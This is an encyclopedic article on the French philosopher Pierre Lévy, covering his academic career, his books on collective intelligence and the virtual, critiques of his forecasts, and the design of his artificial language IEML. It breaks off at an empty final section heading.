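# Pierre Lévy: career, books, the IEML language and views on artificial intelligence

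## Education, teaching posts and honours

Pierre Lévy, born in Tunis in 1956, is a French philosopher who writes about how computers and networks affect human thought and culture. He is best known for *L'Intelligence collective* (1994), a book on how members of a group might recognise, coordinate and use what each of them knows. Since the 2000s he has worked mainly on IEML, an artificial language meant to make meaning computable.

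Nearly everything public about Lévy's career comes from Lévy himself, in interviews and two CVs. The longer CV is on the website of his company, INTLEKT, and runs to 2024. The other, Planetwork's *Pierre Levy*, stops in 2000. The two CVs agree on the outline of his career but differ on some dates.

### Studies in Paris

Lévy went to school in France and moved to Paris from the south in 1975. He studied history at the Sorbonne, and in Peters (2015), *Interview with Pierre A. Lévy, French philosopher of collective intelligence*, he named the Annales school as a strong influence. These historians studied long-term trends, quantities and ways of life, and had little interest in kings, treaties and battles. Lévy still tends to take this long view, treating the internet as part of a history that begins with the invention of writing.

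He was also reading philosophy on his own at the time, and discovered that one of his favourite living philosophers, Michel Serres, taught history of science at the same university. Serres knew the hard sciences well and linked them to the humanities by finding the same structures in both. Lévy followed his courses for almost fifteen years, first as a regular student and then as a listener. In 1979 he wrote a master's thesis under Serres on communication, knowledge and teaching in the computer age, which were broadly the subjects he worked on for the next forty years. He received the degree, in history of science, in 1980.

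For his doctorate he moved to the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school for the social sciences, to study with Cornelius Castoriadis, a Greek philosopher, economist and psychoanalyst. Castoriadis held that history produces forms that nobody could have deduced from what came before, and his usual example was the appearance of philosophy and democracy in ancient Greece. Lévy's 1983 thesis, *L'idée de liberté dans l'Antiquité grecque* (the idea of liberty in Greek antiquity), was part of that inquiry. He told Peters that he chose the subject to improve his knowledge of the classics and because free will had always puzzled him.

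Several biographies list Lévy's 1983 degree as a doctorate in sociology, the discipline in which he wrote his thesis on Greek liberty. It is unclear which kind of doctorate he received, because France still awarded more than one in 1983 and Lévy writes only "PhD".

Lévy says his supervisor Serres left him "completely free" and his other supervisor, Castoriadis, gave him no guidance beyond the seminars. He also met Michel Foucault, Edgar Morin, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard at their seminars or at conferences. After Serres and Castoriadis, he ranks Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari highest, especially their joint book *Mille plateaux*. Deleuze exchanged a few letters with Lévy about his books and liked how he adopted their concepts but gave them different content. Guattari became a friend in the last years of his own life and encouraged Lévy to ignore academic consensus.

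In 1993 Lévy was studying the *Guide for the Perplexed* by Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, along with a long line of medieval thinkers who held that a single "active intellect" passes ideas down from God to individual human minds. He told Peters that this was "the moment" when his own idea took shape. He kept the idea of one intellect common to all humanity, but in his version it would grow from the knowledge of living people, connected by computers, instead of coming from God.

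### CREA and the history of cybernetics

In the early 1980s Lévy taught the social and legal aspects of computing at the University of Paris VI, and then epistemology and cognitive science at the University of Technology of Compiègne. At the same time he did research at CREA, a centre at the École polytechnique in Paris. Jean-Pierre Dupuy had gathered a group there to study the origins of theories of self-organisation, which explain how order arises in a system without anyone directing it. Through the group Lévy met the biologists Francisco Varela and Henri Atlan, and Heinz von Foerster, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

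His part was historical. In 1986 the centre's journal, *Cahiers du CREA*, printed five of his papers, totalling close to 150 pages. The longest is about the work of Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist. In 1943 McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as units that carry out logical operations, a forerunner of today's neural networks. Another paper is a content analysis of the research done at von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. The other three are a short note on the lives of McCulloch and Pitts, an essay on Wittgenstein and cybernetics, and an anthropological reflection on the idea that everything is calculation.

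Lévy therefore knew the early history of neural AI well before he did any practical work in AI. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, he helped to build expert systems, which take the opposite approach to neural AI, answering questions from rules that human specialists have spelled out.

### Montréal, Nanterre, Paris 8, Trois-Rivières

From 1987 to 1989 Lévy was a visiting professor in the communication department of the Université du Québec à Montréal, where he taught the use of computers in communication. He returned to France to teach educational technology at the University of Paris-Nanterre as a *maître de conférences*, the permanent rank below full professor.

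The two CVs part company mostly in these years:

| Post | INTLEKT | Planetwork |
|---|---|---|
| CREA, École polytechnique | 1984–1985 | 1983–1986 |
| Paris-Nanterre | 1989–1991 | 1990–1992 |
| Neurope Lab, Geneva | 1990–1995 | 1991–1995 |
| Government group on distance learning | 1991–1993 | 1992–1994 |

Most of this matters little, but for the last row, the earlier dates fit better. Édith Cresson, the prime minister who commissioned the group, held office from May 1991 to April 1992, and Lévy told Peters that the group worked in 1991 and 1992. The government rejected the group's proposal. The work led to the "knowledge trees", a software system for mapping what the members of a community know, and Lévy co-founded Trivium, the company that developed it. He also co-founded Neurope Lab, a small non-profit laboratory for research on the knowledge economy.

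In 1991 Lévy earned a further qualification in information and communication sciences at Grenoble. Planetwork calls it a second PhD, as does the 1994 biography in *Pierre Lévy*, a page in the International Symposium on Electronic Art's ISEA Archives. In the introduction to his interview, Peters calls it a "Habilitation (PhD)". It was almost certainly the *habilitation à diriger des recherches*, which French academics take after the doctorate and need to supervise doctoral students and, as a rule, to apply for a full professorship. Lévy already had a doctorate, and he became a full professor two years later. English has no word for the habilitation, which would explain why biographies for foreign readers call it a PhD.

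Lévy was a professor in the hypermedia department of the University of Paris 8 at Saint-Denis from 1993 to 1998. His best-known books date from this period, as does a report on cyberculture for the Council of Europe. In 1998 he left France for good and became professor of cyberculture and social communication at the Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières. He left that post in 2002, but Cairn.info's author page *Pierre Lévy* still lists him there, beside a publication from 2021.

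### The Ottawa chair

In 2002 the University of Ottawa appointed Lévy full professor in its communication department and holder of the Canada Research Chair in Collective Intelligence. The Canada Research Chairs are a federal programme, begun in 2000, that pays universities to recruit and keep strong researchers. A university nominates a candidate, and outside experts assess the nomination. Established scholars (Tier 1) are funded for a renewable seven-year term and younger ones (Tier 2) for five years. The professorship is an ordinary university job that continues after the grant ends.

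This explains why biographies are vague about when Lévy "left Ottawa". In the INTLEKT CV he dates the chair from 2002 to 2016 and the professorship from 2002 to 2019. The chair's fourteen years equal two Tier 1 terms. He was still using the chair title on the opening slide of a 2013 talk, *Quelles compétences cognitives pour la société du savoir?*, and Peters introduced him as the chairholder in 2015. The 2016 end date rests on Lévy's word, though nothing contradicts it. Other evidence is consistent with the professorship ending in 2019. He describes his Ottawa courses in the present tense in a 2018 article, and in the autumn of 2019 he was teaching a ten-class seminar at the Université de Montréal.

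The programme's official citation, which Peters reprints, defines collective intelligence as the capacity of human communities "to cooperate intellectually in creation, innovation and invention" and credits Lévy with being "essentially the first" to focus research on the subject. That credit is generous. Lévy told Farley and Lollini (2019), in *Collective Intelligence, the Future of Internet and the IEML*, that he thought the expression came from ethologists who studied ants, bees and other social animals. A more defensible claim is that he was among the first to make collective intelligence in computer networks the centre of a research programme.

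The chair worked mostly on IEML. It organised an international workshop on the language in New York in December 2005, and a third such workshop took place in Ottawa in March 2008. Lévy also published two conference papers with the engineer Abdulmotaleb El Saddik in 2004, on collaborative software and the semantic web.

Lévy's current university affiliation is with the Université de Montréal. He calls himself "associate professor" on his blog, while INTLEKT lists him as "associate researcher". The first title probably misleads English readers, because in Québec a *professeur associé* is normally an outside scholar who collaborates with a department. The salaried rank that English speakers call associate professor is *professeur agrégé*. Either way, his university role is an affiliation, and his main occupation is now the company.

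### Honours

According to his CV, Lévy became a fellow of the Royal Society of Canada, the national academy for the arts, humanities and sciences, in 2004. Existing fellows elect new ones for their research. Fellowship is for life and carries no post or salary. Each year's new fellows form a class, and the Society publishes a short statement of what each has done (Société royale du Canada, *Promotion 2023*, 2023). Fellows put FRSC after their names, or MSRC in French, and Lévy used MSRC on his 2013 slides, next to the initials of the chair.

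*La Machine univers*, his first major book, won the book prize of the French association of computer scientists in 1987. In 2002, Ontario gave him its Distinguished Researcher Award for the project he brought to Ottawa. Italy has honoured him more often than any other country, with a Calabrian prize for *L'Intelligence collective* in 1996, a medal from the president of the Senate in 1999, a communication award from the culture ministry in 2004 and the philosophy prize of the city of Udine in 2023. He has also been invited to speak in Brazil, where five of the eight talks he lists for 2014 took place.

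### Teaching with Twitter

At Ottawa, Lévy built his communication courses around social media, a method he has described chiefly in *Comment j'utilise les médias sociaux dans mes cours à l'université* (2018). He began cautiously, asking students at the end of a class to tweet the most interesting idea they had heard, then scrolling through the answers on the classroom screen. After a few years he had them take all their lecture notes on Twitter under a course hashtag, so that the class produced one collective notebook. Students could compare their understanding with their neighbours'. He used the last part of each session for questions, with the feed on the screen, and answered any remaining ones online afterwards.

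Lévy told Farley and Lollini that when he can read his students' notes, he sees their misunderstandings at once. This is most useful in large classes, where a lecturer cannot ask every student whether they have followed, and his classes sometimes had more than two hundred students.

In INTLEKT's 2025 interview *Are social networks and AI responsible for our misfortunes?*, Lévy recalled that he "forced" students to register on Twitter, pick half a dozen subjects and compile a list of accounts to follow for each one. The lists had to be balanced, with experts or supporters of opposing views, to widen the students' field of view. Master's and doctoral students kept their research notebooks as public blogs, where they posted reading notes, hypotheses, data and first drafts. Supervisors could then spot a bad direction early, and other teams working on the same subject could get in touch.

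He also tried to make assessment collective. In one "Twitter exam" he posted twenty statements and students judged them live. No reaction meant the statement was false, a heart meant it held some truth, a retweet meant the student broadly agreed, and a retweet with a heart meant the student agreed completely. The class then reviewed the answers, and he asked which misjudgement was the most catastrophic. Students named different ones, and he took a point off everyone who had made any of them. The scheme is ingenious but has an obvious gap, since students lose no points for an error that nobody in the room recognises as serious.

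Lévy later replaced the exam with "learning stories". Twice a term, each student reread the collective notebook, chose the best notes, questions and pictures, and arranged them into an account, with comments, of what they had learned. Grades depended on this online participation, and Lévy says the arrangement would have been impossible otherwise.

Lévy reports that the vast majority of students liked his way of teaching, were less bored and learned better. As support, he offers a page of warm student comments (Lévy, 2016). One student calls the course the best of a lifetime, and another admits to having been very sceptical at first. But Lévy chose the comments himself, from blog posts that students published under the course hashtag. The courses graded students on what they published, which gave them good reason to be kind. He offers no comparison with a class taught in the ordinary way,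 and no measure of what students remembered a year later. He presents the article as a personal history, says that he does not claim to be a model, and on the 2016 page offers his course data to any education researchers who want to analyse them.

In the 2025 interview Lévy blames the big web companies for a "toxic" design that hooks users for the sake of advertising, yet he required his students to have accounts with two of them. He argues that students already use these services and that a university should teach them to do so in a more cultivated way. Closed educational platforms, in his view, cut a class off from outside experts and other learners. He also wanted students to notice that every post is a publication for which they are responsible. That is a reasonable lesson, but students could not choose to learn it in private. The public platforms also proved less durable than the collective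 memory he hoped to build on them. Storify, one of the two tools he recommended for the learning stories, shut down in May 2018, a few weeks after his article appeared.

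## The books of 1987 to 2002 and the idea of collective intelligence

Lévy published about a dozen books in French between 1987 and 2002. He wrote first about how computers affect thinking, then about what a group could do with shared computers, and finally about the government of the planet. Only three of these books appeared in English: *L'Intelligence collective* (1994) in 1997, *Qu'est-ce que le virtuel ?* (1995) in 1998 as *Becoming Virtual*, and *Cyberculture* (1997) in 2001.

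### From calculation to hypertext

*La Machine univers* (1987) is about a tension between language and calculation. Some cognitive scientists held that the mind was entirely computation. Lévy, as he recalls in *La sphère sémantique* (2011), could not believe that a machine working step by step on electrical states would reproduce lived experience or the meaning of words. Yet he thought computing mattered enormously as an intellectual technology, a tool that changes how people remember, reason and communicate. He divided the human past accordingly, into a prehistory based on speech and a history that began with writing, in which people endlessly reinterpret texts. Computing was now opening a "posthistory", in which information is judged by whether it works and no longer by what it means, and calculation, which had served language, comes to dominate it.

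Teachers and researchers from two Paris universities studied the book in a seminar in the late 1980s and then debated it with Lévy. Their readings are in Mœglin's *Culture et paradigme informatique* (2018 reissue). Annie Bireaud objected that nothing prevents anyone from writing the history of computerisation, and that Lévy was more or less doing so. Pierre Mœglin and Bernard Miège made the more damaging complaint that Lévy treated technology as something outside society with its own logic, and left out the economic interests and social relations that shape it. Miège adds that by the time of the debate Lévy had moved closer to the sociologist Bruno Latour and had given up the idea that technology develops on its own.

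*Les Technologies de l'intelligence* (1990) is calmer in tone. Lévy took the notion of intellectual technologies from Jack Goody, an anthropologist who studied the effects of writing on thought, and used it to develop what he called cognitive ecology. On this view, thinking arises from a mixture of brains, cultural forms, social networks and tools, so a new tool disturbs the whole mixture. Lévy treats the computer as the next intellectual technology after speech, writing and print. In Montréal he had also discovered hypertext, text with links that let each reader take a different route, and he predicted, before the Web was public, that hypertext and computer networks would merge.

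In *L'Idéographie dynamique* (1991), a project that began with a European grant, Lévy asked whether the computer, if it is a new medium for thought, should have its own form of writing. The alphabet records the sound of speech, and people invented it when they had no other way to record sound. Lévy asked what they would invent now, with animation, instant communication and machines that manipulate symbols. He proposed a language of moving images that people could use to show one another their mental models of a complicated situation and adjust them together. The language remained a proposal, but writing the book forced him to learn linguistics, and he says the book greatly influenced IEML.

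### The knowledge trees

The knowledge trees were the most practical product of these years. Michel Serres headed the government group on distance learning, whose tasks included finding a way to give credit for skills that people acquire outside school. Lévy and the mathematician and sociologist Michel Authier designed the trees for this purpose and described them in *Les Arbres de connaissances* (1992).

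A member of a community declares a skill, which enters the system as a *brevet*, a small certificate. Each brevet comes with a test, which may be an exam, a practical trial or the word of people who already hold it. Anyone who passes gets the brevet, whatever their diplomas. The software then draws a tree based on the order in which members gained their brevets. Skills that people tend to learn first form the trunk, skills they learn last form the leaves, and skills that the same people often hold share a branch.

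In an invented example, a repair club has four members. Ana learned to use hand tools, then to solder, then to mend radios. Ben learned hand tools and soldering. Chloé learned hand tools and then sewing, and Dev did the same before learning upholstery. Everyone began with hand tools, so that brevet is the trunk. Soldering is one branch, with radio repair as its leaf, and sewing is another, with upholstery as its leaf. Ben can see that radio repair is a possible next step and that Ana is the person to ask. If Ana leaves, the radio leaf disappears, and the club can see which skill it has lost. A school might require a physics course before radio repair, but physics isn't on this tree because no member learned it.

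A tree shows only what a group already has. To show what is missing, Lévy devised a grid of nine cells, which became the starting point for IEML. He took grammar, dialectic and rhetoric, the basic subjects of medieval education, and gave them wider meanings: basic abilities, dealing with others, and getting others to act. He crossed these with signs, people and things. The repair club would have many entries in the cell for technical know-how and might have none in those for negotiation and leadership.

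It is much less clear how the trees fared in practice. In his 2011 account, Lévy writes that schools, companies and associations could use the system, but he names none that adopted it, and there is little public evidence that any did. Unfortunately, only use could settle the worry that a map of who knows what would help employers decide whom to dismiss, as well as helping colleagues find a teacher.

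The idea that anyone could be a teacher was not new either. In the 1994 book, Lévy acknowledges a large debt to the French movement for reciprocal exchanges of knowledge, which Claire and Marc Héber-Suffrin led.

### The 1994 definition

Lévy wrote *L'Intelligence collective* in 1992 and 1993, when less than one per cent of people were online. He points out in the 2025 INTLEKT interview that the word "web" does not appear in the book. In *“Collective Intelligence”, by Pierre Levy*, Nielsen quotes his four-part definition of collective intelligence in Robert Bononno's English translation.

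Lévy begins by describing collective intelligence as "universally distributed". He explains that "no one knows everything, everyone knows something", and that all knowledge resides in humanity. No higher authority, whether God, a university or an expert, holds all of it.

Lévy also describes collective intelligence as "constantly enhanced". The French is *sans cesse valorisée*, and *valoriser* can also mean to recognise the worth of something, which the English translation doesn't convey. Lévy has this second sense in mind. In a passage from organism.earth's *All quotes from Pierre Lévy’s Collective Intelligence*, he complains that societies worry about economic and ecological waste while they ignore and humiliate the intelligence around them, in everything from school reports to unemployment.

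The phrase "coordinated in real time" refers to the role of computers, which can give people scattered across the world the shared space they need to find one another and see how their knowledge fits together. The knowledge trees were one attempt to provide such a space.

Finally, collective intelligence must lead to an "effective mobilization of skills". A group that knows a great deal but never uses it does not qualify. Skills must be identified before they can be mobilised, which requires recognising kinds of skill that no diploma covers.

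Only the first part of Lévy's definition describes something that already exists. Knowledge is spread around in any group, even a badly run one, but the group has to work to value, coordinate and use it. The definition is therefore partly a description and partly a goal, and much of the later argument about whether Lévy was right comes from reading the goal as a description. He added that the purpose is for individuals to recognise and enrich one another, not to worship the community.

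### Crowds, hives and earlier uses of the term

Many people confuse collective intelligence with the "wisdom of crowds", which the journalist James Surowiecki made famous. Jenkins (2006), in *Collective Intelligence vs. The Wisdom of Crowds*, distinguishes them clearly. Surowiecki's model relies on averaging many independent guesses. Jenkins cites a test in which players diagnosed cancers from real medical images inside a mock-up of an online game. A typical player reached about 60 per cent of a trained pathologist's accuracy, while the averaged result of thirty players equalled the pathologist's. If the players had talked, they might have copied one another's mistakes and spoiled the average. Lévy's model, by contrast, depends on discussion. People share what they have found, correct one another and reach an understanding that none of them had at the start, as the editors of a Wikipedia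 article do.

Lévy distinguished collective intelligence from a group mind. He wrote in 1994 that it makes individuals more different from one another rather than melting them into an "indistinguishable magma", and he warned in a 2014 paper that it "does not and will not have autonomous consciousness". Some of his imagery could suggest otherwise, however. In *Collective Intelligence: A Civilisation*, an essay from his years at Trois-Rivières, he compared online forums to the synapses of "one giant brain" and described human minds as joining in the network's "hypercortex".

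The term "collective intelligence" is older than Lévy's work, as he acknowledges, though admirers often credit him with introducing the concept. The psychologist David Wechsler published "Concept of Collective Intelligence" in 1971, and the biologist Nigel Franks called army ants "a collective intelligence" in the title of a 1989 article. John B. Smith's *Collective Intelligence in Computer-Based Collaboration*, which also linked the idea with computers, came out in 1994 too. Somos Más' *Collective intelligence a first approach* makes the narrower claim, which may be true, that Lévy was the first philosopher to bring the concept into the debate on digital media. Nielsen credits him only with being the first, as far as Nielsen knew, to develop the term at length.

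### The four spaces

The second half of the 1994 book sets out a theory of history. Lévy describes four "anthropological spaces", worlds of meaning that people make with their techniques, language and customs. The first, earth, is the world of hunter-gatherers. The second, territory, came with farming and the state, and the third, commodities, came with world trade and industry. The fourth, the knowledge space, is still emerging. In the authorised Spanish translation, Lévy's *Inteligencia colectiva* (2004), some chapters each compare the four spaces on a single point, such as identity or the tools people use to find their way.

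| Space | What identifies a person | Tools for finding one's way | Where knowledge lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Kinship | Stories | The living body |
| Territory | Property and nation | Maps | The book |
| Commodities | Job and wealth | Statistics | Hypertext |
| Knowledge | What the person knows and can do | "Cinemaps", moving maps of a group's knowledge | The "cosmopedia", a shared encyclopedia that users explore as a space |

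Older spaces persist when a new one emerges. A volunteer who edits Wikipedia still has a family, a passport and a job, and Lévy holds that the higher spaces depend on the lower ones. But the leading space can change. He thought the knowledge space could take the lead because machines had taken over much of farming, industry and the handling of messages, so the economy would come to centre on inventing things and creating bonds between people, which no machine could fully do. Nielsen found this argument provocative but unconvincing, because other things also remain scarce.

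The scheme is more useful as a set of contrasts than as history. Lévy puts hypertext under commodities and places the cosmopedia in the future, but the scheme doesn't explain how people would get from one to the other while companies own the network. Mœglin had already made the same criticism of *La Machine univers*.

### The virtual

In *Qu'est-ce que le virtuel ?* (1995), Lévy does not use "virtual" in its everyday sense of unreal or online. He takes his distinctions from Gilles Deleuze. Geoffroy (2014) explains in *Pharmacologie du virtuel* that Deleuze opposed the possible to the real and paired the virtual with the actual.

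A house can illustrate all four terms. A kit house in a catalogue is possible, because the designer has settled everything and the house lacks only existence. When someone builds it, it becomes real and looks just like the picture. Suppose instead that a family has little money, a steep plot and a grandmother who cannot climb stairs. Their need for a home is virtual. It exists and pushes them to act, but it is a problem without a finished plan. The house they eventually work out is actual, an answer that nobody could have deduced from the problem. Lévy was most interested in the reverse movement, from the actual to the virtual, which he called virtualisation. The family, already settled in a house, might ask again what they need a home for and find answers they had not considered.

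In the 2000 essay *La montée vers la noosphère*, Lévy wrote that the human world has been virtual from the start because it is full of unused possibilities, so in this sense computers did not create the virtual. This makes the concept interesting as philosophy but weak as an account of technology. *The Meanings of Virtual in Pierre Lévy*, a Brazilian study of the books of 1995 and 1997, concludes that the 1995 concept is so broad as to be sterile for explaining digital media, partly because it ignores digitisation. It also finds that by 1997 Lévy was relying mostly on other senses of the word. Pimenta (2001), in *O conceito de virtualização de Pierre Lévy e sua Aplicação em Hipermídia*, objects that Lévy based virtualisation on theories of verbal language, which suit hypermedia badly because hypermedia mixes several codes.

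### Cyberculture and the planet

Lévy wrote *Cyberculture* (1997) as a report for the Council of Europe, partly to calm European elites who saw Orwell's Big Brother in the internet. Its central idea is the "universal without totality". A sacred book or a legal code can reach everyone, but its single meaning is supposed to hold everywhere. The internet can also reach everyone, yet nobody can close it or give it one overall meaning.

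*World philosophie* (2000), which Lévy counts among his less academic books, extends the idea to all of humanity. He saw humanity moving towards a unity that would leave its political, religious and cultural differences in place. *Cyberdémocratie* (2002) grew out of a report for the European Commission. The Commission would not publish the report or give up the rights to it, so Lévy wrote a different book and widened the subject from Europe to the world. He predicted a new freedom of speech online and new forms of political debate.

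Lévy makes his most far-reaching predictions in the Trois-Rivières essay, originally a speech for the opening of a digital art centre in Seoul. He expects citizens to vote on laws electronically and a world government to end war. He also expects three or four giant companies to dominate each sector of the economy and become "a sort of planetwide public service", which ordinary people would keep in check through what they buy and where they invest.

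### Use by other writers

Lévy's clearest influence is on media studies, through Henry Jenkins. New Learning Online's *Jenkins on Collective Intelligence and Convergence Culture* quotes Jenkins naming three concepts behind *Convergence Culture* (2006): media convergence, participatory culture and collective intelligence. Jenkins added close study of actual groups, which Lévy had not supplied. One chapter follows fans of the television show *Survivor* who pooled scraps of information to work out the results before broadcast. The idea spread further through Jenkins. Digital History Hacks' *Pedagogy for Collective Intelligence* (2006) applied it to historians working online, and slides from a 2015 media course on MIT OpenCourseWare list both writers.

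The idea also reached public health in Latin America. The Pan American Health Organization published the Spanish translation of *L'Intelligence collective* online in 2004, and Lévy let it do so free of charge. Alberto Pellegrini Filho, who headed its research unit, hoped the book would help bring ordinary citizens into debates on science and health.

Jenkins borrowed from Lévy with reservations, writing that "all kinds of ethical and intellectual issues" stood between the present and the knowledge culture Lévy describes.

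### The charge of optimism

In *Le Culte de l'Internet* (2000), the French sociologist Philippe Breton attacked enthusiasm for the network as a new religion and treated Lévy as one of its prophets. Lévy's Trois-Rivières essay helps explain why, since it calls the coming of cyberspace "a religious revolution" and devotes a whole section to the ascent towards grace.

The charge does not fit his whole career. In *La Machine univers*, Lévy feared a world without meaning, in which people could keep the memory of being human only in their private conscience. François Poulle, a member of the seminar, found the book too dark. Lévy's optimism came later, with his work on hypertext and the knowledge trees.

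Lévy gave his fullest answer in the 2025 INTLEKT interview. He said he had never claimed that technology develops collective intelligence by itself, only that developing it was the best use people could make of technology. He called the knowledge space "a regulatory ideal for action, not a factual prediction", meaning a goal to work towards. He cited Wikipedia and free software such as Linux as evidence that people had made progress towards it.

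Lévy already made this defence in the Trois-Rivières essay. He opened it by describing his method as "poetic imagination" and not scientific prediction, and said he chose hopeful signs on purpose, without claiming that all was well. But the same paragraph begins with "I foretell the coming of one planetwide civilisation", and in the 2025 interview, a few lines after denying that he had made a prediction, he says that the change he "predicted 30 years ago seems obvious today". In 2011 he also cited Barack Obama's online campaign and the Arab Spring as confirming *Cyberdémocratie*. He cannot take credit for the forecasts that came true and call the rest ideals. The defence works for the knowledge space, which he had already defined in 1994 as something to be achieved, but much less well for the later books.

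When Farley and Lollini suggested to Lévy in 2019 that nationalism, wars and a separate Chinese internet contradicted *World philosophie*, he replied that literacy had risen from 15 per cent at the end of the nineteenth century to more than 80 per cent, and that extreme poverty had fallen sharply. These trends are good reasons for hope about humanity, but most of that progress began long before the internet, so they are weak evidence of what networks do.

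His forecast about companies is the hardest to defend. A few giants dominate the web, as he expected, but by 2025 he was calling them oligopolies whose commercial strategies may be harming adolescents' mental health. He asked how anyone could oppose their power and admitted that the question was easier to ask than to answer.

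## IEML, a language for computing meaning, and the company INTLEKT

In the knowledge space that Lévy described in 1994, people who know related things often describe them in different words, so software that matches words will not connect these people. IEML (Information Economy MetaLanguage) is his attempt to solve this practical problem. The language has about 3,000 words and a regular grammar, and a program can work out how two expressions are related in meaning from their form. He intends it mainly for metadata, the labels that organise other data.

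### The argument from compartmentalised knowledge

A hospital database might have a "carer" field for the nurse on duty, while a social-services database uses "carer" for the relative who looks after the patient at home. A program that merges the two will mix up nurses and relatives unless somebody explains the difference. Semantic interoperability is the ability of separately built databases or models to exchange concepts without this confusion. Lévy points out in a conference talk, INTLEKT's *Knowledge Representation and Semantic Interoperability with IEML* (2024), that common file formats do not provide it. With RDF, a web standard for recording statements about data, both systems can open the same file, but each designer still decides what "carer" means.

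Lévy (2022), in *IEML*, a paper for the Brazilian journal *Matrizes*, presented this as the main obstacle to AI in general. INTLEKT's *IEML* is a later version that also discusses ChatGPT. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Neural AI learns patterns from data but holds no explicit concepts that another system could take over, so new projects often start from scratch.
2. Symbolic AI does have explicit concepts, but each team defines its own for a narrow domain, and the resulting models do not fit together.
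3. Joining neural and symbolic AI leaves the problem in place, because neither has a way of sharing concepts across domains.
4. People do share concepts across domains. After enough talk, a specialist in one field can teach something to a specialist in another, because they have a natural language in common.
5. Machines cannot rely on natural language for this, because it is ambiguous and they lack the common sense to pick the right meaning.

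Therefore AI needs an artificial language with the range of a natural one, in which each expression has a single meaning that machines can compute and people can read.

Lévy is right that symbolic AI's ontologies, formal lists of the categories in a domain and the relations between them, are hard to combine. He blames the Semantic Web, a project to make web data readable by machines, for giving each concept a separate identifier, as if every word were a proper noun. That is a little unfair, since the web's ontology language lets designers define one concept through others, though it gives them no common vocabulary to start from. He also admits partial exceptions to his argument, such as Wikidata, an open database that people and machines can both read, and BERT, a language model that developers train once on general text and then adapt. His claim about ambiguity has aged worst, and much of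 the case for IEML now depends on it.

### From six primitives to a word

IEML covers only part of what people usually call meaning. In INTLEKT's *Theoretical Principles*, Lévy distinguishes the idea that a sentence evokes from its truth and its effect on listeners. IEML encodes the idea and leaves truth and effect to its users, so people can lie in IEML, as they can in French.

The language starts from six primitives, which INTLEKT's *Semantic primitives* explains: emptiness (E), virtual (U), actual (A), sign (S), being (B) and thing (T). "Virtual" covers anything abstract or potential, and "actual" covers anything concrete. A sign stands for a thing, and a being interprets the sign. Emptiness works like zero in arithmetic and fills any slot that would otherwise be blank.

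A word has three ordered slots. As INTLEKT's *The Construction of Words* explains, Lévy calls them substance, attribute and mode in homage to Spinoza, and he calls the act of filling them multiplication. Order matters: sign followed by being is a different word from being followed by sign. If the mode is empty, writers leave it out. The five primitives other than emptiness can fill the first two slots in twenty-five ways, and each combination has its own lower-case letter. Nine of the letters combine sign, being and thing:

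| Substance | with sign | with being | with thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | s, reflection | b, language | t, memory |
| Being | k, society | m, emotion | n, world |
| Thing | d, truth | f, life | l, space |

INTLEKT's *IEML Lower-Case Letters and their Dialectics* gives a reason for the meaning of each letter in one group. For instance, a sign that someone inscribes in a thing becomes memory, and beings who share signs such as flags, laws and contracts form a society. Another six letters stand for actions (know, want, can, say, commit, do), six for the corresponding actors, and four for the phases of a cycle of acting and perceiving.

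These letters go into the same three slots to make longer words, and the process can repeat up to a sixth layer. In k.i.-, the word for "gift", k combines being and sign to mean society, and i combines actual and thing to mean doing. Society is the substance, doing is the attribute, and the mode is empty. The dots close the two letters, and the final hyphen shows that the word belongs to the second layer. Without abbreviations, the word is a string of nine primitives: B, S, E, A, T, E, E, E, E. INTLEKT explains the combination by saying that gifts weave the social bond through a material act. Putting "gift" in both the substance and attribute slots gives k.i.-k.i.-', "economic good", on the theory that the economy grew out of increasingly complex exchanges of gifts.

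Nobody could have worked out "gift" from its parts alone, because society plus doing could equally have meant "festival" or "public works". Six primitives in nine places allow about ten million strings, and Lévy chose which few would be words and what they would mean. The claim that meaning in IEML is computable therefore needs qualifying, because a program computes how words are related only after Lévy has assigned their meanings.

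### Tables of related words

The relations come from tables, which Lévy calls paradigms. Linguists use "paradigm" for a set of words that can replace one another in a sentence, such as the names of colours. In English, the spelling of "red" and "blue" doesn't show that they belong together, but in IEML all the words in a table share some letters. Each word belongs to only one main table. According to INTLEKT's keynote *Semantic Computing with IEML* (2022), there are 120 tables, on subjects from landscapes and body parts to complex feelings. The table for scientific disciplines, their objects of study and their specialists has 392 words.

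"Gift" is in a table of fifty-four words that crosses the nine letters above with the six actions. On the same row is k.a.-, "chief", which combines society with commitment. A program can therefore detect that gifts and chiefs both have to do with society, though nobody has entered that fact. It can also detect reversed pairs. In INTLEKT's *IEML Paradigms*, y.u.- (know, say) means "to question" and u.y.- (say, know) means "to respond". The form shows that the two words are a pair, though again it does not show which meaning belongs to which word.

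The meaning of a letter in IEML can change from table to table. In the colour table, S, B and T stand for blue, yellow and red, which are unrelated to signs, beings and things. Lévy explains that each primitive has a main meaning but also marks a position in a pattern, so any set of three can use S, B and T. This lets a very small alphabet express many concepts, but a reader has to recognise the table before interpreting the letters.

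### Sentences

When the dictionary has no word for a concept, users build a sentence for it. INTLEKT's *Sentences* gives the example of a mother telling her child a story, with English words in place of the codes:

| Role | Content |
|---|---|
| Root, usually the verb | tell a story, in the present |
| Initiator | the mother |
| Interactant | the story |
| Recipient | the child |
| Cause | by means of a book |
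| Time | before sleep |
| Place | in the house |
| Intention | coloured by love |
| Manner | with happy smiles and caresses |

The root role must be filled, but each of the other eight can be empty or hold either a word or a whole sentence. Eighty inflections mark features such as tense and number, 131 prepositions refine the roles, and 29 junctions function like "and", "but" and "because". Angle brackets enclose proper names, numbers and other data that are not general concepts.

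The English translation on the same page ends with "before she falls asleep". An English reader may wonder whether the mother or the child is about to sleep, and the IEML version does not settle it, since it has only "before sleep". The English also omits the caresses and changes the smiles to laughter, though Lévy calls it a literary translation, so it need not match exactly. The example still shows that a sentence can leave out information the reader wants even when every word in it has one meaning.

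IEML sentences also form tables, which could save designers work. In an ontology of mental health that he designed, Lévy wrote one sentence about problems of perception with two variable roles. One role takes five problems, such as pain and hallucinations, and the other takes six senses. The editor then generates thirty categories, which a designer would otherwise have to enter one by one. Functions can likewise create links in bulk, for instance between opposites such as "to the right" and "to the left". A clinician would still need to check whether each category is a symptom that patients have.

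### What "regular" means

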